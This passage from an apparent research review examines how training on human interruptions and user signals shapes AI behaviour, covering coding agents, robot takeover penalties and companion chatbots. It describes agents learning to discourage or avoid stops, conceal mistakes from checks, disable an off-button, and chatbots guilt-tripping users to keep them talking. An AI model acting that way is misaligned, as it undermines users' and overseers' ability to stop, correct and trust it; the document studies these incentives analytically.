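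Filtering out interrupted episodes can also distort what an agent learns about its options. *Safely Interruptible Agents* warns of this in a footnote, and *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short technical note, works through an example. An agent chooses between a gamble worth 1/3 on average and an alternative worth 1/2. If someone interrupts the agent every time the gamble turns out badly, and the developer deletes those episodes, only the good outcomes remain in the data and the gamble appears to be worth 2/3. The agent then prefers the gamble, even though it is worth less and leads to more interruptions.

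El Mhamdi and colleagues found that deletion is harmless if the chance of an interruption depends only on the situation and the agent's action, not on the action's result. Users of coding agents often break this condition by stopping a run after seeing its results. For example, a programmer may let the agent run a command and press stop only when the output looks wrong.

Discarding stopped runs while punishing failed ones can teach a model to provoke stops. Suppose an agent attempts the same bug eight times. Two attempts pass the tests and earn 1, and six fail and earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each failed attempt scores 0.25 below average and training makes it less likely. If a user stops one of the failing attempts and the developer discards it, that attempt has no effect on training, as if it had been exactly average. When a run is going badly, a stop therefore avoids the penalty for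 failing. Behaviour that provokes stops at such moments, such as starting a very slow command, can become more common without the model planning to be stopped. Cursor had a version of this problem when it discarded broken tool calls.

Length limits provide some evidence from real language models. Developers usually cap the length of an answer during training and cut off any answer that reaches the cap. They can then give the unfinished answer a negative reward or leave it out of the update. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, argues that penalising these answers adds noise because the reasoning may have been sound. Leaving them out made training more stable and improved results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that a penalty falls on text the model wrote correctly before the cut.

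But leaving out cut-off answers also removes the pressure to finish in time. Li and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models to write code and found that answers grew faster, and ended up closer to the limit, when more of the cut-off answers were excluded. Excluding only 30% of the eligible answers made answer length grow about as fast as excluding all of them. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the share of answers that hit the limit rose under one method of excluding them. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also reports that answers tended to get longer with a limit of 20,000 tokens.

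Whether it is better to leave cut-off answers out of training or penalise them seems to depend on how often the limit cuts off good answers. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), leaving them out helped when the limit was about 8,000 tokens, but at 32,000, penalising them worked better and produced more concise answers. A tight limit cuts off many good answers, whereas a generous one mostly catches answers that have gone on too long. A length limit is much simpler than a user, because it applies the same rule every time and a model can't delay it by explaining itself. Even so, these experiments show that a model's behaviour can drift towards the kind of ending that is left out of training.

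### Treating a stop as a truncation

A developer can estimate how a stopped run would have continued instead of discarding it. Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish a termination, where the task ends, from a truncation, where something outside the task cuts it short. For example, a walking robot's run terminates if the robot falls over, but is truncated if the experimenter's time runs out while it is still walking.

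Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed why the difference matters. At a termination, the learning target is just the last reward, because nothing more will follow. At a truncation, it should also include the reward the agent could still have expected:

target at a termination = r

target at a truncation = r + γ × (estimated value of the situation when the run was cut off)

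Pardo and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. An agent that treated the time limit as the end of its task, and could see how much time was left, learned to throw itself forward at the last moment and fall over. An agent trained with the missing value filled in learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours, even though its training runs lasted only 200 steps. They recommend the same treatment for any run cut short by something outside the environment. The treatment is now standard for time limits in one branch of the field, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

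In the coding agent example, every run that finishes earns 1, so when a stop is treated as truncation, the expected remaining return of a stopped run is also 1. The stop probability then has no effect on the return, and each way of working earns 1 − k. Evasive, concealed and careless work all earn 1.00, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding stops. But careful work earns only 0.90, because the extra checks still take effort and no longer bring any benefit. Truncation therefore also keeps the agent from learning to avoid the fault.

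A separate penalty for errors makes careful work the best choice again. With a penalty of 1 per error, careful work earns 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and the other three each earn 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70. Any error penalty above 0.4 would have the same effect.

Adding the error penalty while keeping the stop penalty is less reliable. With a stop penalty of c = 1, careful work earns 0.75 and evasive work 0.68, but at c = 4, careful work earns 0.60 and evasive work 0.65. Evasive work earns more once c exceeds 2.75, because a larger stop penalty increases the advantage of avoiding stops until that advantage outweighs the penalty for errors.

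The error penalty also needs to come from a check that concealment can't fool, such as tests the agent can't edit or a reviewer who reads the code rather than the summary. If the check finds every error in careful work but fewer than half of the errors in concealed work, concealed work again earns more than 0.85 and becomes the better choice.

It is also difficult to estimate the return the agent would have earned if it hadn't been stopped. If the estimate is too low, the agent still loses reward at each stop and has a reason to avoid being stopped. An estimate that is too high rewards the agent for being stopped. GRPO has no value model to supply an estimate, so developers using it would have to add one or find another way to determine how the run would have ended.

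Riedl and Harrison tried the second option. When the human pressed the button, their system connected the agent to a simulated copy of the grid, where it kept working and earning reward while the human moved its real body. The agent earned the full 9,967 points and never learned to disable the button. But if the system returned control immediately, the agent lost points walking back to its work, and in one layout it learned to disable the button every time. The researchers also warn that if the simulation were easier than reality, an agent might learn to seek interruptions.

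For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to copy the project at the moment of the stop, let the agent finish in the copy and test the result. Copying files is easy, but a copy can't reproduce a colleague's reply or a payment sent to a real bank. The tests could also show whether the user had stopped a good run or a bad one, which would recover some of the lost training signal.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose another way to remove the incentive, by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would still try to do well in a run of ten steps or a hundred, but would not prefer either to the other, so it would have no reason to resist a shutdown that shortened its run.

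Like truncation, this approach aims to make the agent indifferent to the stop. It does not use what the stop might reveal about the user's wishes, which the off-switch game takes as its starting point.

### When stop avoidance is likely

The four-way example assumes that evasive work is available, that the agent tries it during training and that training then reinforces it. Any of these assumptions may not hold. An agent that can only edit files and never addresses the user has few ways to discourage a stop. An interface that shows every edit before it takes effect also removes some of the ways an agent could do this.

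Training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs, and it is slow to reinforce behaviour that rarely occurs. Suppose the agent works evasively in one run out of 1,000 and splits the rest equally among the other three ways of working. With c = 1, evasive work earns more reward, but the policy gradient at first pushes the agent about 160 times as strongly towards concealed work because concealed work is much more common. A short training run may therefore produce an agent that hides its mistakes but has hardly begun to discourage stops. Riedl and Harrison also note that if the button is far from the work, the agent takes much longer to discover that disabling it increases its reward.

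Evasion may also reduce the agent's reward. For careful work to score higher in the example, that reduction would have to exceed 0.14 with no stop penalty, or 0.30 at c = 4. A developer could achieve this by detecting and penalising evasion, but the penalty for evasion would have to grow with the stop penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) analyses a similar problem in a small simulated world and finds that a fixed penalty can be enough if the rewards it must outweigh are bounded, but that rewards that can grow without limit eventually exceed it.

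The effect of the penalty also depends on how much the agent can influence the user's decision to stop it. A chatbot that writes one answer has little influence, because it has only its words to work with and the user may stop it after a few seconds for reasons unrelated to the answer. Training might still favour agreeable openings, or answers short enough to finish before the user can stop them. A long-running agent can also affect the circumstances in which the user decides. It can choose the order of its actions, how much it reports and whether it does the risky part while the user is likely to be watching. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, it can make its current action look acceptable and also steer towards situations where interventions are less likely.

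An agent can also lower its chance of being stopped by finishing sooner. If the user has a 0.5% chance of stopping it at each step, a 200-step run has a 63% chance of being stopped and a 100-step run has a 39% chance. The agent could shorten its runs by working efficiently or by skipping its tests.

On the other hand, a long run makes it harder for training to identify what caused the stop, which is known as the credit assignment problem. The simplest method penalises all 200 steps equally, and the effects on irrelevant steps largely cancel out only over many runs. The effects on steps that change the chance of a stop remain, whether those steps are mistakes or evasive. More data therefore helps training find the steps that affect whether the user clicks stop, but it doesn't help training distinguish mistakes from evasive steps.

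A developer can limit this by concentrating the penalty on the steps just before the stop. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step taken 100 steps earlier still receives 37% of the penalty, but with a factor of 0.9 it receives almost none. The shorter horizon makes training less likely to reinforce evasive preparations made early in a run, but it also leaves early mistakes almost unpenalized if the user notices them late. If the agent rewrites the payment code at step 20 and the programmer notices at step 120, most of the penalty falls on whatever the agent was doing just before step 120.

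## Robots trained to avoid human takeover

Robotics researchers have been the most open about using interruptions as negative reward. While a robot arm practises a task, a supervisor watches with a joystick or 3D mouse. If the robot seems about to fail, the supervisor takes control, steers it back on course and then lets go. Many methods train the robot to imitate these corrections. Some also penalise it for needing them. Like the stop penalty in the previous section, this gives the robot a direct incentive to avoid takeovers.

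### How RLIF learns from a takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision gives the car a useful warning, but a car that copied the driver would learn to brake late rather than to stay out of such situations.

RLIF therefore learns from the timing of the takeover:

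1. The robot acts until the supervisor takes over.
2. The last step before the takeover gets a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0, including those under human control.
3. The supervisor hands back control, and the system stores every step, whoever was in control.
4. An off-policy algorithm trains the robot on all the stored steps.

The robot gets no reward for completing the task. It learns only from the takeovers and from whatever good behaviour the stored data contain.

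As in Q-learning, each step's value includes the discounted value of what follows, so a penalty can also lower the value of earlier steps. Suppose a robot tilts a peg at step 10 and the supervisor takes over after step 30. Step 30 gets the −1. Step 29 has no penalty, but it leads to a step worth −1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its value moves towards −0.99. If a different action at step 30 would have avoided the takeover, the robot learns to take that action, and the value of step 29 rises back towards 0. If the peg was already stuck, the negative value spreads back to the tilt at step 10, which ends up at about −0.82. With enough varied data, most of the blame falls on the point where the robot could still have done something better.

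Q-learning ignored the interruptions in the off-switch experiments because those interruptions only replaced the agent's action. Interruptions in RLIF also change the reward, so the same kind of algorithm learns to avoid them.

### What RLIF assumes and guarantees

RLIF works only if the timing of takeovers contains information about the robot's mistakes. Luo and colleagues modelled the supervisor like this:

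chance of a takeover = β if the supervisor's action would be better than the robot's by more than δ, and 1 − β otherwise

β is typically set to 0.95, so the simulated supervisor nearly always steps in when the robot's action is worse by more than the tolerance δ, and rarely does otherwise. The supervisor may judge actions by a higher standard than they can meet themselves. For example, someone may see that a robot is holding a peg badly but be unable to insert it either.

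The researchers proved a limit on how far a robot that earns the most reward under this rule can fall short of the best possible policy:

robot's shortfall ≤ the smaller of (supervisor's own shortfall, shortfall of the policy they judge by) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here ε measures how often the robot's actions differ from those of the supervisor or of the policy the supervisor judges by. The robot performs roughly as well as the better of the two, apart from small faults that the supervisor tolerates. These faults can add up, and with a discount factor γ of 0.99, the last term can reach 100 times the tolerance.

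The proof also rules out stop avoidance by assuming that the supervisor always sees how good the robot's action is. The robot can then make takeovers less likely only by acting better.

In simulation, RLIF worked well when the assumption held. One supervisor scored about 20 at controlling a two-legged walking robot, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. With this supervisor, RLIF reached 103, while HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections, reached 12. RLIF scored only 19 when the same supervisor took over at random moments, and 34 when the supervisor judged actions by a very poor standard. With the most skilled supervisor, though, RLIF scored 107 with random takeovers and 109 with well-timed ones, so good corrections can make up for uninformative timing.

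With RLIF, a real robot arm supervised by a human learned within about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20 trials. Researchers in 2026 use RLIF mainly as a baseline, and some of their findings contradict its assumption about when people take over.

### A takeover as costly as a crash

Takeover penalties in simulated driving predate RLIF. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a car to turn left onto a busy road and to steer through congestion. The car earned 10 points for reaching its goal and lost 10 for a collision. It also lost 10 each time a human took over, however long the human then drove.

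Wu and colleagues argue that such a large penalty doesn't change which policy is best if people always take over just before the car would enter an unacceptable situation. Their proof uses a known result that extra rewards don't change which policy is best if they depend only on which situations the agent enters and leaves, because they cancel out over a run.

The researchers concede that the condition is hard to meet, because people's judgement varies from person to person and with their physical and mental state. The proof also has a gap, because the extra rewards cancel out only if the car gets its points back when it returns to safety, and the training method never returns them. The car therefore still gains by avoiding takeovers, whether or not they were justified.

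### A small penalty with a cap

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, use a much milder penalty. Their robot starts with a fixed policy that imitates 20 human demonstrations, and it learns to add corrections to that policy's movements. It earns 10 for completing the task and loses 2 for failing. A takeover also lowers the reward for the I steps before it:

new reward = old reward − λ × ρ^i, for i = 0, 1, …, I − 1

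Here i counts backwards from the last step before the takeover, λ is the penalty for that step, and ρ sets how quickly the penalty fades for earlier steps. The penalty fades because it is less certain that earlier steps had anything to do with the takeover. In the experiments, I was 3, λ was 0.05 and ρ was 0.6. The last step therefore loses 0.05, the one before it 0.03, and the one before that 0.018, for a total of 0.098.

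Only the first two takeovers in an episode incur a penalty, so the penalties total at most 0.196, or about 2% of the reward for success. The robot's discount factor is 0.97, so when it is about to succeed, finishing one step later lowers its discounted reward by 0.3. That is more than the maximum total penalty, so the robot has little incentive to avoid takeovers in ways that slow down the task.

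Iavorskaia and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty on the easier of their two peg-insertion tasks. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, the robot reached 92% in 30 minutes and was still learning, and the supervisor had to intervene throughout. The robot also learns by imitating the supervisor's corrections, and without that imitation, success fell to 20%. The researchers ran this comparison on only one task, so the penalty's effect may differ on harder ones.

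### When people really take over

RLIF and Res-HIL both place the penalty just before the takeover. This makes most sense if people react promptly and consistently to bad actions.

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently operators time their takeovers. They collected 100 videos of robots failing at manipulation tasks and had two operators watch each one five times, marking when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the takeovers differed in timing by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100, which is over three seconds. The robot's behaviour can't explain these differences, because each operator was rewatching the same videos.

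Res-HIL's robot takes seven steps a second, so its three penalised steps cover only about 0.4 seconds. If a supervisor reacts a second late, the direct penalty misses the mistake. Off-policy learning can still assign some of the penalty to the mistake, but it needs more data.

Zhang and colleagues keep RLIF's penalty of −1 and add a reward of 10 for success. Their system, GAINS, estimates the range of returns that each action might lead to, while RLIF estimates only the average. It then compares several actions and picks the one whose worst outcomes are least bad. It can therefore reject an action that usually succeeds but sometimes leads to a takeover, and choose a slightly less promising one that never does. On a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, 44 percentage points more than RLIF. RLIF also did poorly at plugging in a real USB connector. The researchers think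 this was because the operator's view was partly blocked, which made takeovers late or inaccurate.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested whether takeovers follow bad actions. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task to estimate how good any action was. The robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't, but its recent progress differed. People tended to step in after the robot had stalled or slipped back.

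They then tested how well three rules predicted takeovers in data that they had set aside:

| Rule for predicting a takeover | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers that the rule predicted |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as often as people really took over | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| When the robot's current action is poor, as RLIF assumes | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| When recent progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

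RLIF's rule predicts takeovers better than chance, so takeovers are related to poor actions, but only loosely. Even the progress rule is wrong more than four times out of five when it predicts a takeover. The corrections were also unreliable, as the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. All eight participants already knew how to operate robots remotely, and the researchers had introduced them to an intervention protocol, which may have influenced when they stepped in.

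If people take over in response to a stall, the −1 penalty falls on a step that may be no worse than the ones before it. In a second experiment, four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn either task within the limits of 8,000 steps for one and 12,000 for the other. The penalty may not have been the cause, because HIL-SERL, which learns from human corrections but doesn't penalise takeovers, also failed.

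Teegavarapu and colleagues propose giving the robot a bonus for steps under human control, to encourage it to explore the situations that the supervisor steers it towards. This creates the opposite danger. If the bonus spreads backwards as RLIF's penalty does, it rewards the mistakes that made the supervisor take over, and the robot can learn to provoke takeovers. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way got stuck before reaching its goal. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value, one with the bonus and one without:

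value with bonus = task reward + bonus + γ × (value of the next situation without the bonus)

The robot chooses actions using a value that includes the bonus. But the value of the next situation never includes it, so the bonus can't affect the values of steps before the takeover. With real people supervising, Q-OIL learned faster than RLIF, HIL-SERL and the other baselines.

### Why the method can work for robots

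Takeover penalties can help despite such noisy timing, partly because a robot arm has few ways to influence its supervisor. It can't explain itself, promise to fix a mistake later or exaggerate how well it did. The supervisor can usually see whether the peg is in the hole, so the easiest way for the robot to look competent is to do the task well.

A robot trained to avoid takeovers could make its mistakes where its gripper blocks the view, or keep moving so that a stall looks like progress. These experiments measured success and takeovers, and were not designed to detect such behaviour.

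Most of these methods also reward the robot for completing the task, which researchers can measure. GAINS, for example, rewards success ten times as much as avoiding a takeover, so a robot that avoids takeovers without completing the task gets little reward. RLIF lacks this safeguard during training because it uses success only to evaluate the finished policy.

Finally, the supervisor watches each episode from start to finish, and episodes are short. RLIF's real-robot episodes lasted at most five seconds, which left little time for a mistake to go unnoticed or for the robot to prepare a way to avoid the supervisor.

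A deployed language-model agent meets these conditions only in part:

| Condition | Robot arm in training | Deployed language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Few ways to influence the supervisor | Mostly holds | Fails, because the agent writes the messages and summaries that users rely on |
| A separate measure of success | Usually holds | Holds for some tasks, such as code with good tests, but many tasks have no such check |
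| A supervisor who watches throughout | Holds | Often fails, because users let agents work in the background |

A robot's supervisor is there to correct it, whereas users stop a coding agent for many reasons unrelated to mistakes. The robotics results show that penalising takeovers can speed up learning under close supervision. They are weak evidence that penalising user stops would improve an agent whose users rely on the agent's report of what it did.

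### Does a falling takeover rate prove improvement?

Even with robots, fewer human takeovers don't prove that the policy has improved. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on five tasks with humans in control for only 0.77% of steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. But automated helpers had largely replaced the human. One steered the robot back towards a successful demonstration, and another followed a programmed plan. Humans and helpers together controlled the robot for 56% of steps, so someone who saw only the human takeover rate would greatly overestimate how much the robot was doing on its own.

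Other measurements were needed to show that the robot had learned. In tests after training, it succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL. On a ring-moving task, the learned policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its separately tested success rate rose from 0% to 88%. Lin and colleagues also had the system withhold automated help at regular intervals and check how far the robot got alone.

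A robot can also become too cautious. When Zhang and colleagues removed one part of their training method, the robot committed fewer safety violations, but its success rate fell by 30.7% because it made too little progress. A supervisor who stepped in only to prevent damage would have had less reason to take over from this robot, even though it succeeded less often.

All six studies measured success as well as takeovers:

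| Study | How the researchers measured success |
|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Benchmark scores in simulation, and 20 trials on each real task |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 simulated drives per scenario after training |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues | 50 preset starting positions per task |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 unassisted trials in simulation, and the last 10 training episodes on real robots |
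| Teegavarapu and colleagues | 100 test episodes in simulation, and usually 10 to 20 on real robots |
| Lin and colleagues | Three runs of 20 episodes per task after training |

Most of these measures are separate from the takeover rate. The main exception is the real-robot score for GAINS, which counts every episode with a takeover as a failure. This stops the robot from getting credit for the human's work, but the score can also rise because the supervisor steps in less often, as long as the robot then completes the task.

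A separate measure also has to check the right thing. In one Res-HIL task, the robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time, because forcing it could damage the parts. HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through. Its success rate was 84% if these trials counted as failures and 100% if they counted as successes. Its successful trials took about 2 seconds on average, compared with 6 for Res-HIL. HIL-SERL would therefore have scored better on a test that measured only speed and whether the lid ended up in place, even though it risked damaging the parts.

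## Companion chatbots trained on regenerations and continued conversation

Developers of companion chatbots, which act as friends, partners or fictional characters, can't test whether an answer succeeded the way robotics researchers could check whether a peg was in its hole. They have relied instead on whether users reply to a message, regenerate it, react with an emoji or come back the next day. Chai Research, Meta and MiniMax have each described what happened when they used such behaviour to choose a chatbot's answers or train it.

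### Chai's experiment

Chai Research runs Chai, an app where people talk to chatbot characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted to make these characters more engaging without paying people to rate answers. In a blog post about the work, Chai Research explains that it is hard to judge how engaging an answer is, so the team looked for signs of a bad one. It chose three: the conversation ended, the user regenerated the answer, or the user edited it.

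The researchers collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a message from the chatbot. Every record included the number of messages the user went on to send and whether they regenerated the chatbot's message. Two labels came from these records:

- The retry label is 0 if the user regenerated the message and 1 otherwise.
- The continuation label is 1 if the user sent at least a set number of further messages and 0 otherwise. Requiring two messages worked better than requiring one, and requiring more than two did not help.

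The team then trained a small reward model to predict a label from the conversation and the chatbot's message. The chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on novels. At each turn it wrote four candidate answers, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score from the reward model. This method, called best-of-N selection (here N = 4), left the chatbot's weights unchanged.

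Best-of-N selection can only increase the frequency of a given kind of answer by a limited amount. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's answers try to make the user feel guilty. The chance that at least one of four candidates does so is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, so users can't see such answers more often than that, even if the reward model always scores them highest. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit because it changes the chatbot's probability of producing each answer. Training the weights on the same labels could therefore have changed the chatbot much more.

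In the main 30-day comparison, Irvine and colleagues gave a different reward model to each of three groups of new users and none to a fourth. They measured retention, the share of users who chatted on the 30th day after their first conversation. All changes below are relative to the fourth group.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of answers regenerated | Retention at day 30 |
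|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

If 10% of users of the chatbot without a reward model came back on day 30, a 24.7% increase would raise that to about 12.5%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows could be chance, though the difference between the first two is less likely to be.

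In this experiment, predicting continuation lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. Predicting retries improved retention about twice as much while barely lengthening conversations. The two signals had these different effects even though developers often treat continued conversation and the absence of a retry as equivalent measures of engagement.

The regeneration rate fell by about 8% in all three groups, and slightly more with the reward model that predicted continuation than with the one that predicted retries. A developer who watched only that rate would have missed all of this and thought the three systems equally good.

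One possible explanation is that a retry is more specific, since the user has read a particular answer and asked for a different one. The continuation label counts against the last messages of every conversation, even when the user had to leave or, as *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) notes, had got what they wanted. But the retry label gives a 1 to an answer the user disliked if they closed the app instead of regenerating. Requiring both conditions avoids this error, which may be why the combined label did well.

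Conversation length also depends on things other than the chatbot's words. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each answer by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. Predicting retries lengthened conversations by 3.6% in the 30-day test, but had lengthened them by 20.6% in a test that lasted hours. The two tests used different users and reward models of different sizes.

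Explicit ratings were less useful. Chai asked for a star rating on 5% of messages, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, which left little to learn from. Reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by less than 10%. Logged behaviour, which a company with a popular app gets for free, was far more plentiful, and adding more of it kept lengthening conversations. Ten times more training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times larger added about 5.

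### Length, retention and the user's good

Both numbers matter to a company that earns money from advertising and subscriptions. Neither measures whether users are better off.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested a way of lengthening conversations without improving them. They had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say they were leaving. People who got a friendly goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed 16 seconds. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, people sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed 98 seconds. Even a reply in which the companion grabbed the user by the arm and refused to let them go raised the average to 1.59 messages.

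People sent more messages out of curiosity when the companion held something back, and out of anger in response to all five of the manipulative replies, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote again, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. One user asked, "Are you threatening me?" If Chai's continuation label were set to one message, that question would count as evidence that the companion had given a good answer.

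In a later experiment, the same tactics made participants more likely to say they would stop using the app. A chatbot that uses them could therefore extend conversations at first but lose users later. This fits the split in Chai's results, but Irvine and colleagues did not report how the content of the conversations changed, so these tactics may not explain the split.

De Freitas and colleagues also said goodbye 200 times to each of six companion apps. Five of the apps replied manipulatively 37% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The study can't show whether training on user behaviour produced these replies. They could also have come from character descriptions or from fiction in the training data, since clingy goodbyes are common in romantic stories.

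Retention is harder to inflate with a single trick, because users have had time to think before returning. But a user who comes back out of loneliness or habit raises retention as much as one who values the conversations. To tell these users apart, a developer would have to ask them how they are doing, and ideally compare their answers with those of users randomly assigned a different version.

### When a regenerated answer is not worse

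Chai's retry label is based on the assumption that users regenerate answers they find unsatisfactory. MiniMax, the company behind the companion app Talkie, gives a different account in *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, based on three years of running the product. It reports that users regenerate mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, because they want to get an important moment exactly right, and concludes that the click is not a pass-or-fail judgement.

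Posts on OpenAI's community forum describe other reasons for regenerating. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a user explains that they regenerated answers to get several variants and choose among them. In *Extend*, a user regenerated because of server errors, and ChatGPT then asked whether the new answer was better or worse than the old one, which the user had never seen. These are only two users, but neither was regenerating to complain about what the model had written.

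The answer a user finally keeps is no more reliable as a sign of quality, because the user may have got what they hoped for or may simply have given up. Chai's blog post hints at this when it treats an edited answer as a sign of a very frustrated user who has already tried regenerating. An edit leaves a record of what the user wanted, but if the user gives up and continues with a mediocre answer, nothing distinguishes that answer from a good one.

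Suppose a user regenerates an answer three times and continues with the fourth. A developer can make three preference pairs from this, with the fourth answer as the chosen one in each. If the fourth answer satisfied the user, all three pairs are right. If the user gave up, the fourth answer is just another random draw, and each pair is right only half the time. If 40% of such series end in satisfaction and the rest in giving up, then

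share of pairs that are right = 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%

Random errors like these shrink the score differences that a reward model learns but don't reverse them. When 70% of pairs are right, the standard preference formula gives an average score difference of about 0.85, compared with 2.2 when 90% are right. More data can make up for some of this. Pairs from persistent users also need a lower weight, because someone who regenerates nine times produces nine times as many pairs as someone who regenerates once.

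Systematic errors do more harm than random ones. If users ask for variants of scenes they already like, the first answer was probably better than usual, and a replacement sampled from the same distribution will on average be worse. Pairs that rank the replacement higher will then be wrong more often than right, and training on more of them reinforces the reward model's error.

One advantage of pairs over Chai's separate labels is that both answers come from the same point in the same conversation. If users regenerate most at emotional high points, many answers there will be labelled zero, and a reward model trained on separate labels could learn that confessions of love are bad answers. Best-of-N selection would then favour candidates that steer the story away from the moments users care about most.

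Labels on single answers can work well when the situation doesn't influence them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a set of preference pairs, kept one answer from each at random and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the full pairs. Because the answers were chosen at random, easy and difficult prompts were equally likely to carry a good label, which product logs don't guarantee.

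The cleanest data would come from an interface that keeps every variant and lets the user continue from any of them. A user who chooses the second of four answers has compared it with the others, provided they read them. The forum user who collected variants was complaining that ChatGPT had stopped keeping them.

MiniMax trains on signals from a large team of annotators who use the product as if they were ordinary users, rather than on raw signals from its users. It adjusts the annotators' regenerations, likes and session times for differences in habits and time of day, and discards examples below a minimum quality. The company says that without these steps, models drift towards controversial or clickbait content or collapse into a bland average. It also found that session time predicted satisfaction much better than the number of turns.

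That finding is only partly reassuring. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, so measuring time would filter out some angry replies. But it would still count the extra time people stayed when the companion promised it had one more thing to say, which made them stay six times as long.

### Hearts, questions and goodbyes

Han and colleagues at Meta went further than Chai by changing the model's weights. Users of the Meta AI assistant can hold down a message and add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in the second week.

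They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. They then used reinforcement learning on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, combining the predicted hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The three versions they tested on real users differed only in the weight given to hearts:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
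|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' judgements. The rate of safety violations also rose, from 11.4% to just under 13% in both versions trained on hearts.

People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also ended messages with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

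Pang and colleagues saw the opposite effect in their BlenderBot experiment, where they selected answers by how users were likely to respond. Choosing answers by the predicted chance of a reply raised the share that asked for information from 32.5% to 47.5%. Choosing them by some of the other signals, including a joyful reply of at least five words, raised the share of all answers that were both off-topic and asked for information from 3% to 8%. The researchers suggest that slightly irrelevant questions may keep the user talking.

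The difference makes sense given where each signal occurs in a conversation. Users can reply only to a message that leaves something to answer, so selecting for replies favours questions. They tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so training on hearts favours goodbyes. Both changes are largely unrelated to whether a question or a goodbye was appropriate.

Annotators' preferences don't always reveal such side effects. When Pang and colleagues selected chatbot answers to draw user replies of at least 20 words, crowdworkers preferred the new answers to the ordinary ones by 12 percentage points, the largest margin in the study. But unfriendly answers became as common as when the researchers selected for any reply at all, perhaps because users also write long replies when they are angry.

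### Why Meta limited user signals to ranking

Another Meta team reached a more cautious conclusion after developing 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) aimed to increase engagement, which they measured in week-long A/B tests by breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them when they did). Seven of the eight publicly released versions improved both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

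The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. The team also trained models to predict five reactions from real users: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. The paper mentions that users regenerate answers, but does not include regeneration among the signals tested.
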